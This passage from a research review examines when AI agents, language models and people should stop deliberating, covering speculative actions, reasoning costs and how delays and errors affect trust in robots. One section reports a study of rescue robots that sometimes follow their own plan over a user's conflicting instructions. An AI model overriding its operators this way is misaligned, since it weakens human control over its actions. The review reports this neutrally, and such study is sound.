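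Tests that pause while the model decides leave out the effects of delay. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) warns that on such tests, an agent that decides carefully but slowly could outscore a quicker one that would perform better in real time. In the multiplayer shooting games of *ROAR* (2026), every model did worse on average in real time, and shooting accuracy fell as the time between game steps got shorter.

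### Training a model to decide when to stop thinking

AgileThinker's designers set how much time the fast model gets in each step. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, instead train one model to choose when to act. They change ordinary training in three ways. The model practises in games that keep moving while it reasons, it sees each new state immediately, even mid-reasoning, and the games speed up from a slow start as training progresses.

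They trained a model with four billion parameters on Frogger, another road-crossing game, and on Snake. They compared it with the same model trained in games that wait, and with a version that had a fixed reasoning limit for each move. The table shows the results on a Frogger task that none of the models had practised, crossing the road and coming back:

| Training | Won, 400 tokens per step | Won, 50 tokens per step | Lost through a bad move, 50 tokens | Lost by not moving in time, 50 tokens |
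|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 49.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed reasoning limit | 97.2% | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0% |
| New method | 94.6% | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

At the faster speed, the model trained in a game that waited for its moves always thought for too long, and the one with a fixed limit on thinking usually moved before it had thought enough. The new method reduced both kinds of error, but at the slower speed it did no better than the fixed limit.

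Giving the model updates while it was still reasoning helped most when it had time to use them. In Snake, at 200 tokens per step, practising in a moving game raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.16 to 0.56, and adding these updates raised it to 0.94. At 100 tokens per step, the updates made almost no difference, but gradually increasing the speed raised the score from 0.57 to 0.90.

The evidence comes from one small model in two simple games, with time measured in tokens. The method also requires the designer to control how fast the world moves during training, which is possible in a simulation but not in a real kitchen. Because the goal and its rewards are given, the model learns how long to reason about its next move, not how long to wait for evidence about what someone wants.

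### Guessing the next step while a slower model decides

Another way to save time is to start on the next step before the current one is settled. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, pair a slow, reliable model or tool with a fast model that guesses its result:

1. The slow model starts work on the current step.
2. Meanwhile, the fast model makes one or more guesses about the result.
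3. The system starts the step that would follow from each guess.
4. When the slow model finishes, the system keeps the work that followed from a correct guess and discards the rest. If every guess was wrong, it continues as usual.

The final decisions come from the slow model, so a wrong guess wastes computing but shouldn't change the outcome. On a long task, the average share of time saved is

p ÷ (1 + p) × F ÷ (F + S)

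where p is the chance that at least one guess is right, and F and S are the numbers of steps per second that the fast and slow models can complete. Even perfect, instant guesses would save only half the time with this method, because it looks just one step ahead.

In chess games between two copies of GPT-5, the system guessed the opponent's next move and began analysing replies to it. With three guesses per move, at least one was right 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time. By the formula, guesses this accurate would have saved 35% if making them took no time. The 19.5% figure comes from only five runs, and the saving varied because some correct guesses led to positions that needed little thought.

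The other tests of the method mainly measured how often it guessed correctly. In a simulated online shop, the fast model predicted what a customer was about to ask and which records the answer would need. It predicted 22% to 38% of these look-ups correctly and took 2 to 3 seconds, while a typical customer might spend 30 seconds typing. This test is closer than chess to the kitchen robot's problem because the system has to guess what a person wants.

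A larger fast model may guess better and still save less time. In *LEAP*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict the actions of a 32-billion-parameter model. Training raised its agreement with the large model from 2–25% to 64–75%, depending on the task. In tests with two different large models, small models trained this way made agents 1.10 to 1.63 times as fast, with no consistent change in how many tasks they completed. On one set of planning tasks, agents were 1.50 times as fast when the small model made the guesses, but only 1.16 times as fast when the large model made them with its reasoning turned off, because each guess took over three times as long.

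### What an assistant can safely start early

Speculation works only if the system can discard a wrong guess without consequences. Ye and colleagues therefore require that the extra steps either have no effect outside the system or be reversible. A system can check whether an item is eligible for return before the customer asks, but it shouldn't delete a record or place an order on a guess. Xu and colleagues run guessed actions in a copy of the environment, and *Speculate with Memory* (2026) excludes any change that can't be undone. When a guessed action would change the real environment, *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) suggests trial runs, a way to roll back changes, or asking a person to confirm.

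Some actions are safe to take early because a later one completely replaces them. Ye and colleagues let a fast model adjust a computer's scheduling settings every second, while a slow model replaced those settings with more carefully chosen ones every 10 to 15 seconds. Response delays averaged 38 milliseconds, compared with 54 when the slow model worked alone. The computer ran on the fast model's settings until they were replaced, so a bad guess could still slow it down for a few seconds.

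Ye and colleagues also count a refund or a replacement as a possible repair. That covers the price of a wrong order, but the customer has still had to deal with it. Even when the software can reverse an action, a wrong guess can take up the user's time, so the loss is often small but not zero.

The slow model's approval protects only against the fast model's mistakes. If the slow model also thinks that a coffee drinker wants tea, the system prepares the tea sooner, but the user still gets the wrong drink. When an assistant is uncertain about the goal, the user has to make the final check. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) describes agents that start using tools before they have the user's full request, then correct any mistakes as the rest arrives. They don't use tools with sensitive effects until the request is complete. These agents were up to 2.2 times as fast as ones that took each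 step in turn. A kitchen robot that worked this way could start heating water at "could you make me a cup of" and leave the last packet sealed until it heard the name of the drink.

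## Do people and language models stop thinking at the right time?

A designer can give a robot a rule for when to stop thinking. But people aren't designed, and language models learn their habits in training, so researchers have to study when they stop.

Classical theories of rational choice define the best action as the one with the highest expected value, without counting the time and effort spent thinking. Experiments since the 1970s have found many ways in which people depart from that standard. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose a standard that people could meet. They assume that a mind has limited time and processing power, work out how such a mind should think, and compare the answer with what people do. Under this standard, a rough guess can be rational if a better one would take more effort than it is worth.

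The economist Herbert Simon made a similar argument in the 1950s, when he defended taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths take their exact definition from AI research by Horvitz, Russell and others. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Resource-rational analysis applies this test to people. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) says it treats bounded rationality as "optimality under constraints".

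### When one guess is enough

In a 2006 study, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to the best estimates from real data. But individual answers varied about as much as the real durations did, as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes.

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, ask whether this could be a good way to decide. Their agent imagines a few possible situations, called samples, each drawn with the probability that the agent assigns to it. It then takes the action that would be right in most of them. If the kitchen robot thought tea had a probability of 0.6 and drew one sample, it would fetch the tea things 60% of the time. It would be right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.6 if it always fetched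 the tea things.

Vul and colleagues average over beliefs from 0.5 to 1, all equally likely. Suppose a right choice earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each sample takes one unit of time:

| Samples | Right choices | Points per choice | Points per 100 units of time if acting takes 5 units | If acting takes 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 0.33 | 5.6 | 1.59 |
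| 3 | 70.0% | 0.40 | 5.0 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 0.43 | 4.3 | 1.71 |

The first sample provides most of the benefit, since even unlimited samples would raise accuracy only to 75%. Taking more samples also leaves time for fewer choices. Vul and colleagues report that one sample is best when acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. Based on the averages in the table, three samples become better than one slightly earlier, when acting takes nine times as long as sampling.

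If mistakes carry no penalty, it can be better not to think at all. Someone with 100 seconds who takes one second to act can choose randomly between two options 100 times and expect to be right 50 times. If they think for a second before each choice, they have time for only 50, so even perfect thinking would do no better. Stopping early when the samples agree, as in Wald's sequential test, hardly changes the average number needed. That number rises when there are more options and each sample takes little time, to as many as 75 in the cases the researchers calculated.

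People seem to think more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues reanalysed 25 studies in which people repeatedly predicted one of two outcomes. Many participants chose each outcome about as often as it occurred, as they would if they drew one sample per prediction. Participants came closer to always picking the more likely outcome in studies where doing so paid more. The correlation between the stakes and the estimated number of samples was 0.61. The studies also differed in other ways, so the stakes may not explain the whole pattern.

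### Why one guess is too few for an expensive choice

The case for taking one sample depends on the agent making many choices in a row, so that deciding quickly leaves time for the next choice. An assistant that suggests the next word as someone types is nearly in that situation, but the kitchen robot is not, because it serves one user and doesn't get another by finishing early.

The calculation also assumes only two actions, with a fixed gain for the right one and a fixed loss for the wrong one. The kitchen robot can heat water for a sure 3 points, but with one sample it always fetches something instead, because the single user it samples definitely wants tea or definitely wants coffee. At a belief of 0.6, it earns 0.52 × 10 − 0.48 × 10 = 0.4 points on average. With three samples it still always fetches, because the most even split is two to one, which gives an estimated probability of 0.67,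 just above the 0.65 threshold for fetching. If a wrong fetch opens the last sealed packet and loses 40 points, the one-sample robot loses 14 points on average.

Vul and colleagues recognise that an agent that draws few samples can overlook a rare disaster. They suggest that the agent imagine high-stakes outcomes more often than their probability alone would justify.

A third assumption is that the samples come from the correct belief. Many sampling programs need a long run of steps to produce one such sample, so even "one sample" may take a lot of computing. If the belief is wrong, more samples only repeat the error. The agent also imagines its samples, so even a thousand of them won't show which drink the user wants.

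### Making people's planning visible

Nobody can directly observe how many possibilities a person considers. In 2022, a team from Princeton University and three other institutions published four experiments that used mouse clicks to make part of this process observable. Participants moved a spider three steps through a web of circles, each of which hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Before moving, they could click circles to reveal the points, starting next to the spider and working outward. Each click delayed them by three seconds, and they could stop clicking and move at any time.

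The researchers calculated the best policy for choosing what to reveal and when to stop, given a cost for each click. In the first experiment, people earned 0.92 fewer points per round than the best policy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than they would have by clicking at random. They clicked on the most promising path 81.5% of the time. The best policy does this between 75% and 100% of the time, depending on the cost of a click.

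People stopped thinking for roughly the right reasons but weighed them differently from the best policy. That policy stops mainly when one path is clearly ahead of the next best, and to a lesser extent when the leading path is good in itself. In a statistical analysis, the size of the lead had nearly five times as much influence as the path's own value on when the policy stopped, compared with about twice as much for people. People were therefore more inclined than the policy to settle for a path that looked good, even if another was close behind.

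In the second experiment, the researchers changed where the large gains and losses were. When these were all on the first step, the best policy was to check every first step before looking further, and when they were all on the last step, it was to follow one path to its end. People changed their approach in the same way. In the third experiment, people could click on any circle from the start, and they tended to look at the end first when the largest amounts were there.

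When the amounts were equally spread out, people also worked forward from the spider more than the best policy does, for 92.4% of their clicks compared with 75.5%. This lost them very little, because working forward was nearly as good there. People also tended to work forward in the fourth experiment, where they planned a road trip and typed in the names of cities to see hotel prices. They departed from this order in 7.2% of their searches, and were more likely to do so when it would help more.

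Clicking may have made people plan more deliberately than they would in their heads. They also had to wait three seconds at each step, a noticeable delay that ordinary thought often lacks.

### Can a hidden cost excuse any behaviour?

The main objection to resource-rational analysis is that researchers can make almost any behaviour look like the best use of a limited mind if they wait until they have seen the behaviour to decide how much effort thinking takes. For example, they could call someone rational for staring into the cupboard for a minute before choosing tea by assuming that thinking takes that person little effort, or for grabbing the first tin by assuming it takes a lot.

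The usual reply is to settle the assumptions first and then predict something new. In Lieder and Griffiths' account, a person's limits stay constant while the researcher works out the best way to think within them. The researchers in the click experiments followed this approach fairly closely. They estimated the cost of a click from part of each person's data and tested the model on the rest. A single cost also can't explain every pattern of clicks. Raising it makes the policy stop sooner, but doesn't make it start at the end of a path when the largest amounts are at the beginning.

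The objection still has some force. The researchers had to add a preference for working forward to predict the road-trip searches well. Without it, a simple rule that checks the nearest cities first predicted people's searches better than the best policy did. The researchers suggest that the preference may come from mental demands that nobody has identified yet. Critics distrust this kind of explanation until someone measures those demands separately.

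The experiments also can't show whether people stop planning too early, because the researchers estimate how burdensome clicking is from people's behaviour. If someone clicks only twice, the researchers infer that clicking is burdensome for that person. They can then test whether those two clicks were sensible, but not whether the person should have planned more.

### Failing quickly and failing slowly

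Language models that reason in text leave a record of how long they worked, so their effort can be compared with people's. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed existing data from six open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Newer models have since overtaken these models. The main task was 400 visual puzzles, each requiring the solver to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. Wang measured people's effort in seconds and the models' effort in tokens.

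Models tended to reason longer on puzzles that took people longer, but the correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.30). Among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. When Wang analysed people and models together, the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for the models as for people.

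One interpretation is that people give up when they see no way forward, while models carry on. People's edits to the grid only partly support this. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had a median of 79, so some people did a lot of work before failing. Wang calls the human pattern selective persistence.

The other two tasks give weaker support. On short questions about physical and social situations, the models again wrote more when they failed, but people's successful attempts were not clearly longer than their failed ones. On a logic task about relations between items, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. A joint analysis still found a difference between the groups, but each model had made only five to eight mistakes.

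The data also include only one attempt by each model at each problem, so a long failure may mean that the problem was especially hard for that model, which would explain both the length and the wrong answer. Most of the models' attempts at the visual puzzles failed (322 of 389 for gpt-oss-120b), so the comparison depends on relatively few successes.

A model that reasons for a long time and still fails should not necessarily have stopped sooner. The model's failed puzzle attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm", and its failed logic attempts repeated themselves more, but continuing may have been reasonable at the time. To test whether stopping sooner would have been better, Wang proposes giving the same model randomly chosen token limits on the same problems. If accuracy levels off while the reasoning keeps getting longer, the extra reasoning is wasted.

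### Teaching models what thinking costs

An earlier attempt to ration reasoning put a price on it during training. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, scored each piece of reasoning as

log P(right answer | question and reasoning) − log P(right answer | question) − 0.1 × log(number of tokens)

This adapts the value of computation to text. If 100 tokens of reasoning raise the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the gain in log probability is 0.47 and the penalty is 0.46, so the reasoning is barely worthwhile. If they raise it from 0.9 to 0.95, the gain is 0.05, which is less than the penalty, so the reasoning isn't worthwhile.

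The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question and was trained on the best-scoring one that led to the right answer. Three small models then used 20% to 37% fewer tokens than they did with two standard methods, at similar or better accuracy. Computing the score requires knowing the right answer during training, which for an assistant would mean knowing what the user wanted. Deng and colleagues later used almost the same formula to reward clarifying questions. They knew what the users wanted because they simulated the users and set their goals.

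*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives the model explicit probabilities and leaves it to reason about the trade-offs. The paper first tests this on a game with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The player can guess a box or check one first, and each check reduces the prize by a known fraction. Suppose the boxes' probabilities of holding the prize are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Guessing the most likely box immediately is worth 0.6 of the prize on average. If each check takes away a fifth of what is left, checking until the location is certain is worth 0.74, so the player should check. If each check takes away half, guessing immediately is better.

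Qwen3-8B, a small model, played 100 such games. When it saw the probabilities and could reason before acting, it followed the best policy in 94% of games. When it saw the probabilities but couldn't reason first, it did so in only 20%. This is a fairer comparison than the 23% it reached without the probabilities, because without them it couldn't know which box was most likely.

The gains were much smaller on more realistic tasks. In one, the model answered factual questions and could search for a document first, but searching reduced the reward for a right answer. If a search leads to the right answer 60% of the time and halves the reward, it is worthwhile only when the model's chance of answering correctly without it is below 30%. Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was, corrected that figure using its record on other questions, and gave the model the corrected figure. The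 average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. Never searching earned 0.226 and always searching earned 0.213.

In the other task, the model wrote code to read data files without being told their format. It could test its assumptions about the format before running the full program, but each test and each full run reduced its reward. A separate predictor estimated the format from the file's name. Giving the model these estimates raised its average reward from 0.229 to 0.240, and from 0.259 to 0.268 when the researchers also trained the model by trial and error. The model trained with the estimates varied its approach according to how much each step reduced the reward, while the model trained without them always ran a test first, even when attempting the full program would have reduced the reward less.

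This fits the earlier evidence that models often fail to apply a threshold to their own confidence. An assistant's designer could similarly correct the model's probabilities for each goal, then give them to the model with the penalty for waiting or asking. The small gains on the realistic tasks suggest that finding good probabilities is harder than using them.

### An agent that manages its own computing

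On a long task, an agent has to decide which partial result to build on, as well as whether to continue or stop. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) gave these decisions to a controller, separate from the "workers" that do the task. In each cycle, the controller updates a short summary of progress, proposes several next steps, and judges which is worth its share of the remaining budget. It then sends workers the instructions and earlier results they need. It can also submit a result and stop.

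The comparison agent had the same workers and the same allowance of model calls, but made each of these decisions in one step from its full history. Both agents ran with three models on four kinds of task: mathematical proofs, visual puzzles, long reasoning problems, and rebuilding a program from its documentation and a copy that could be run but not read. The agent with the separate controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons at the largest allowance. In program rebuilding with GPT-5.5, it passed 71.5% of the hidden tests on average, compared with 63.7% for the comparison agent and 58.0% for OpenAI's Codex.

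Part of that gain probably came from doing more work. With GPT-5.5, the simpler agent stopped after using only about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while the agents with a controller used roughly 89% or more. But extra work alone did not guarantee a large gain. With Opus 4.8, the simpler agent went from 376 calls to 768 as its allowance grew, and its score rose by only 2.6 points.

The controller's own calls count towards the allowance, so it may not be worth using on a short job. With Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, the agent with the controller scored 56.6%, against 62.7% for the simpler one. It also did worse on the chess problems in the long reasoning set. From a first look at the records, Dahal and colleagues think it sometimes kept checking a correct answer until it rejected that answer.

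The controller persisted partly because its instructions for the proofs, puzzles and reasoning problems told it to continue by default and to stop only if it would stake the whole run on an answer. This makes sense when an early wrong answer is worth little and nobody is waiting. The researchers limited the number of calls, not time or tokens, so the results don't show whether the controller would suit someone who needs help within a minute.

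Stopping at the right time also depends on recognising a good answer. On the proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The controller's verdicts ranked the correct proof higher 88% of the time. The controller's advantage was smaller with the other two models.

### When more thinking cannot reveal the goal

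All these language-model experiments use problems with a known standard of success. The puzzle grids contain the rule, and hidden tests check the rebuilt program. More work can bring the solver closer to the answer. But a user's request may not contain the answer, and then more reasoning can't find it.

A model may have difficulty distinguishing these situations. A model that habitually keeps reasoning when it is stuck would do well if the user's meaning were somewhere in a long email thread, but would only keep the user waiting if they had never said which drink they wanted.

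Ding and colleagues studied the problem closest to an assistant's, because their model could look for outside evidence, while Dahal and colleagues' controller had nobody to ask. But a user may be undecided or tired of questions, whereas a file always has a definite format and can be tested without bothering anyone.

Wang's proposed experiment could be adapted to test goal inference directly. Researchers would write pairs of requests, one that a careful reading of the context would clarify and one that only the user could. They would randomly vary the model's token limit and measure how often it pursued the goal the user intended. A model that stops at the right time would keep reasoning about the first request when the limit allowed, but would soon ask the user, hedge or act on its best guess on the second.

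## How do delays and wrong guesses affect users' trust?

The kitchen robot's payoffs so far cover only one visit. A user who waits too long or gets the wrong drink may make their own tea next time, in which case the robot earns nothing. At a belief of 0.6, watching until one drink is two signals ahead earns 5.88 points per visit, and heating water at once earns 3. If the wait made people use the robot less than 51% as often as they would use the quicker one, the quicker one would earn more overall.

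Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behavior, such as how often people use the robot. Satisfaction is how much they like the experience. Someone may trust the robot but make the tea themselves because that is quicker, or distrust it but rely on it because they can't reach the shelf. Studies of delay and error differ in which of these they measure, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

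### Waiting for an answer

In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, Maehigashi and Yamada (2023) measured both trust and reliance in an online experiment with 100 people. The participants had to name the emotion in photographs of faces, with help from a fictitious partner that the researchers presented as an AI program, a robot or another person. For each of 40 photographs, participants learned how long the partner would need, from 1 to 20 seconds, and chose whether to answer themselves or let the partner answer. Those who chose the partner waited that long but never saw its answer.

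Longer waits went with lower trust (standardised coefficient −0.73) and less reliance (−0.72), so when the wait was one standard deviation longer, trust was 0.73 standard deviations lower. In a second experiment, 19 students did the task beside a small physical robot, and the coefficients were −0.26 for trust and −0.39 for reliance.

The smaller numbers don't show that people are more patient with a physical robot, because the researchers averaged ratings within groups of different sizes before fitting the model. The groups had about 15 people online and about four in the second experiment. Averaging over more people removes more individual variation, which makes this kind of coefficient larger even when the effect on each person is the same.

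Reliance may have fallen partly because participants were impatient and could avoid the wait by answering themselves. They may also have taken a long estimate as a sign that the partner found the photograph difficult. Because the answers stayed hidden, participants could never see whether a slow partner's extra time had been worthwhile.

People who could read the answers reacted differently. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. Its responses started after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and each person had the same delay throughout. Half the participants created things such as slogans, and the other half gave advice, for example on a friend's career change.

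Delay had no significant effect on trust, which averaged between 5.80 and 6.19 out of 7 in every group. People also sent about as many requests when responses took 20 seconds as when they took 2. They rated the responses as less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11), and as less useful after 2 seconds (6.19) than after 9 (6.44). Among the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the assistant was thinking, while 14% suspected a technical problem. The researchers chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small loss of trust.

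Delay did more harm in spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk to nine characters in virtual reality, such as a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. The characters replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When the characters showed no sign of activity during the wait, people found those that took 6.5 seconds less competent than those that took 1.5, and were less willing to talk to them again. Of the 54 people, 33 named a character with the longest delay as the one they liked least. The questionnaire had no separate question about trust, though its competence question included the word "reliable".

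### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Maehigashi and Yamada | Tan and colleagues | Maslych and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Judging faces | Writing and advice | Spoken errands |
| Longest wait | 20 s | 20 s | 6.5 s |
| Partner announced the wait | Yes | No | No |
| People received the answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delays each person experienced | All | One | All |
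| Effect of longer waits | Less trust and reliance | No clear effect on trust, more thoughtful | Less competent, less willing to return |

Hidden answers can't be the whole explanation, because the people in virtual reality heard every reply, and 49 of the 54 agreed that the characters understood them. Announcing the wait can't be the whole explanation either, because the virtual characters didn't warn people that they would have to wait. The type of conversation probably matters. Maslych and colleagues cite earlier research in which silences longer than four seconds disrupted speech, whereas chat assistant users are used to waiting for text.

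Another likely reason is that participants in the two studies with negative results had both short and long waits to compare. Tan and colleagues gave each participant only one length of delay, and nearly a fifth of those who waited 20 seconds every time did not report noticing any delay. If comparison makes a wait seem long, an assistant that usually answers at once but sometimes pauses could lose more trust than one that is always slow. To find out, researchers would have to vary these features one at a time.

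### After a robot makes a mistake

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, used money to measure how reliable people thought a robot was. They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 either on the robot or on a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet. The score ran from −5, very confident in the coin, to 5, very confident in the robot. The table shows how the average score changed after the first video:

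| What the robot did first | It then stopped | It then binned the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to grip the bottle | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Made no mistake | – | +1.31 |

In the middle column, freezing did more damage than handling the wrong object, but the evidence for any difference between the failures was weak. It just missed the researchers' standard after they corrected for running several tests. The frozen robot also never finished the task, so its score reflects a failure as well as a delay. The result is therefore weak support for acting early on a guess. Of the people who saw the thermos video, 42% thought the robot had done what it was supposed to do.

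The right-hand column better separates the effects of delay and failure. A robot that froze for 15 seconds and then succeeded did about as well as one that succeeded immediately, and so did a robot that first handled the wrong object. There were no clear differences in this column, but with about 30 people per video, the analysis could have missed moderate ones.

The bets also don't account for the harm a mistake does, because they measure whether people expect the robot to succeed next time. A bystander loses nothing when the robot puts a thermos in the bin, but the thermos's owner might prefer a robot that froze instead.

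Trust can recover even when mistakes continue. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), a study of robots that bathe and feed people, found that in the bathing task, younger adults' trust fell when the errors began, then returned to its earlier level as they spent more time with the robot. Perhaps they learned that the errors were harmless. People might be less forgiving of a robot that repeatedly opened the wrong packet.

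### Testing delay and error together

None of these experiments varies the length of a delay and the rate of errors independently, so designers can't use them to compare the two effects on trust. Tan and colleagues used the same model at every delay, and Maehigashi and Yamada hid the answers. The robot in the betting study never both froze and handled the wrong object in the same video.

When the kitchen robot is 60% sure that the user wants tea, it can fetch the tea things at once and be right 60% of the time, or watch for about three signals and be right 94% of the time. An experiment that compared only a robot that acts at once with one that waits would show which one people trust more, but not how much of the difference came from the delay. To measure that, the experiment would also need a robot that is right 94% of the time without waiting, and one that waits but is right only 60% of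 the time.

With all four robots, researchers could check whether waiting lowers trust by the same amount at both levels of accuracy. It may not, because a wait that ends in the wrong drink may be especially annoying. About 14% of Tan and colleagues' participants who noticed a delay said that waiting was acceptable if the response was good. Participants should want a particular drink, use the robot many times, and be free to make the drink themselves, so that the experiment measures reliance as well as trust.

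### When people want to keep control

In shared autonomy, a robot that guesses wrong also pushes against the user's steering. In Fu and colleagues' study of a robot arm with a changing list of goals, one comparison system took longer because people had to keep overriding it until it guessed correctly. Even though users told another system, SAPS, their goal out loud, 8 of the 12 ranked it last, and some complained that it "often resisted their inputs". These findings concern satisfaction, since the study didn't measure trust.

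*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) found that more robot autonomy improved people's performance but made them feel less in control. In earlier studies it cites, participants sometimes preferred to steer without help even though they did worse. People don't always prefer more control, though. Javdani and colleagues found that people preferred the robot that helped more when the task was spearing food.

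People can prefer manual control without distrusting the robot. *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024) reports that people steering a robot along a path trusted it more, and followed the path more accurately, when it had more control. Those who struggled to follow the path trusted the robot less. The robot in that task didn't have to work out which of several things the person wanted. Taking control may therefore reduce trust only a little when the robot does the job well, but much more when it takes the user somewhere they don't want to go.

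*Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) asked people to rank robots with four levels of autonomy for household jobs. In risky situations, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, people had a significantly stronger preference for robots that prioritized their control. But a robot that users had programmed themselves largely preserved their sense of control, even though it acted on its own. A user who has told the kitchen robot to make tea on weekdays might therefore be comfortable when it starts early, because it is following the user's own rule.

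A robot can also give people control by asking for help. *When To Seek Help* (2024) studied a robot that collected objects and could either try to pick one up alone or ask its human supervisor to do it. Using a model of the supervisor's trust, the paper suggests that asking during complex tasks can raise trust, though designers would have to weigh that benefit against the burden of answering.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, tested robots that sometimes refuse instructions. Sixteen students directed two robots in a simulated rescue after an earthquake, where only the robots could detect a gas leak. In one version, the robots had a fixed chance of following their own plan over a conflicting instruction, based on the trust the student reported after practising. In the other, the robots estimated trust from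 the student's commands, adjusted their autonomy to match, and explained their decisions when trust was low.

With the adaptive robots, the students avoided an explosion in almost every run, sent fewer commands and reported more trust. All 16 preferred them, though two still wanted a way to override them. The study doesn't show whether the explanations or the changing autonomy caused these results. The comparison also put the fixed robots at a disadvantage, because students with little initial trust got robots that usually obeyed, even when the student didn't know about the gas.

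### Showing the user what the robot believes

If users can see a wrong guess early, they can correct it before it does much harm. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested this with 25 people who used a game controller to steer a robot arm. They put groceries on shelves and, in a more cluttered scene, sorted recycling. Each person tried steering alone, shared autonomy without a display, and shared autonomy with four ways of showing the robot's guess:

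- a box on a screen around the most likely object
- boxes around all the possible objects, with the robot's confidence in each
- a voice that named the most likely object
- a voice that named the likely objects and gave percentages

All four increased the share of time in which the robot's guess matched the person's goal, and the guess changed less often. The program that inferred the goal stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from people steering differently once they knew the robot's guess.

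Trust improved less consistently. In the sorting task, the single box raised the average trust rating from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. It also had the highest average in the shelving task, at 5.28 compared with 4.40 without a display, but that difference was not statistically clear. None of the other displays clearly raised trust in either task. For shelving, 52% of participants preferred the boxes with confidence figures, while for sorting, where there was more to look at, 48% preferred the single box. When they could see what the robot was doing, only 4% preferred to steer alone for shelving and 8% for sorting.

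A display would help the kitchen robot if it led more users to object in time. For example, the robot might say it will get the tea things when it believes there is a 0.6 probability that the user wants tea. Its average payoff would then rise by 0.8 points if the share of coffee drinkers who stop it rose by 10 percentage points.

Showing the guess also changes the evidence the robot gets. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) found that people gave a robot arm less input when a screen showed the robot's belief about their goal. A user who sees the right object on the screen has little reason to keep steering. The lack of input is then a sign of agreement, which a robot will miss if it learns only from joystick commands.

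The robot can also reveal its guess by how it moves. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot arm that has inferred that its user wants a tissue, but its most efficient path could equally lead to a cup. The method chooses movements that make progress and show clearly which object the robot is reaching for.

This can conflict with hedging. In the earlier example, a robot hand is 50 cm from both a cup and a block. Moving 10 cm straight ahead leaves it 42.4 cm from each, but the user can't tell from that movement which object the robot predicts they want. Moving 10 cm directly towards the cup is much clearer, but leaves the hand 40 cm from the cup and 48.2 cm from the block. If the robot assigns the cup a probability of 0.6, the hand is then 43.3 cm from the user's goal on average, just under 1 cm farther than if it had moved straight ahead. The clearer movement may still be worth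 it if it prompts a user who wants the block to correct the robot sooner.

### Visible thinking and pauses for show

Chatbots often show text about their "thinking" before they answer. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested how such text affects people who ask for help with a habit or a difficult feeling. The 234 participants saw either no such text, a statement that the chatbot aimed to be supportive, or a statement that it aimed to give expert guidance. The statement stayed on screen for five seconds before the advice appeared.

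People rated the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust when it showed the expert statement, and 61.7 when it showed none. Only one of the four questions behind that score was about trust, and the others were about whether the chatbot understood the person. Ratings of competence did not differ clearly. People who saw no thinking also got their advice without the five-second wait, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from that of the delay.

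The statements did not describe how the chatbot had produced its advice. GPT-4o wrote them in response to a separate instruction to express values and intentions, and the instruction for the advice was the same in all three groups. Even so, one participant said that the expert statement "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". By contrast, the display of a robot arm's guess shows what is actually guiding the arm, and the user can check and correct it.

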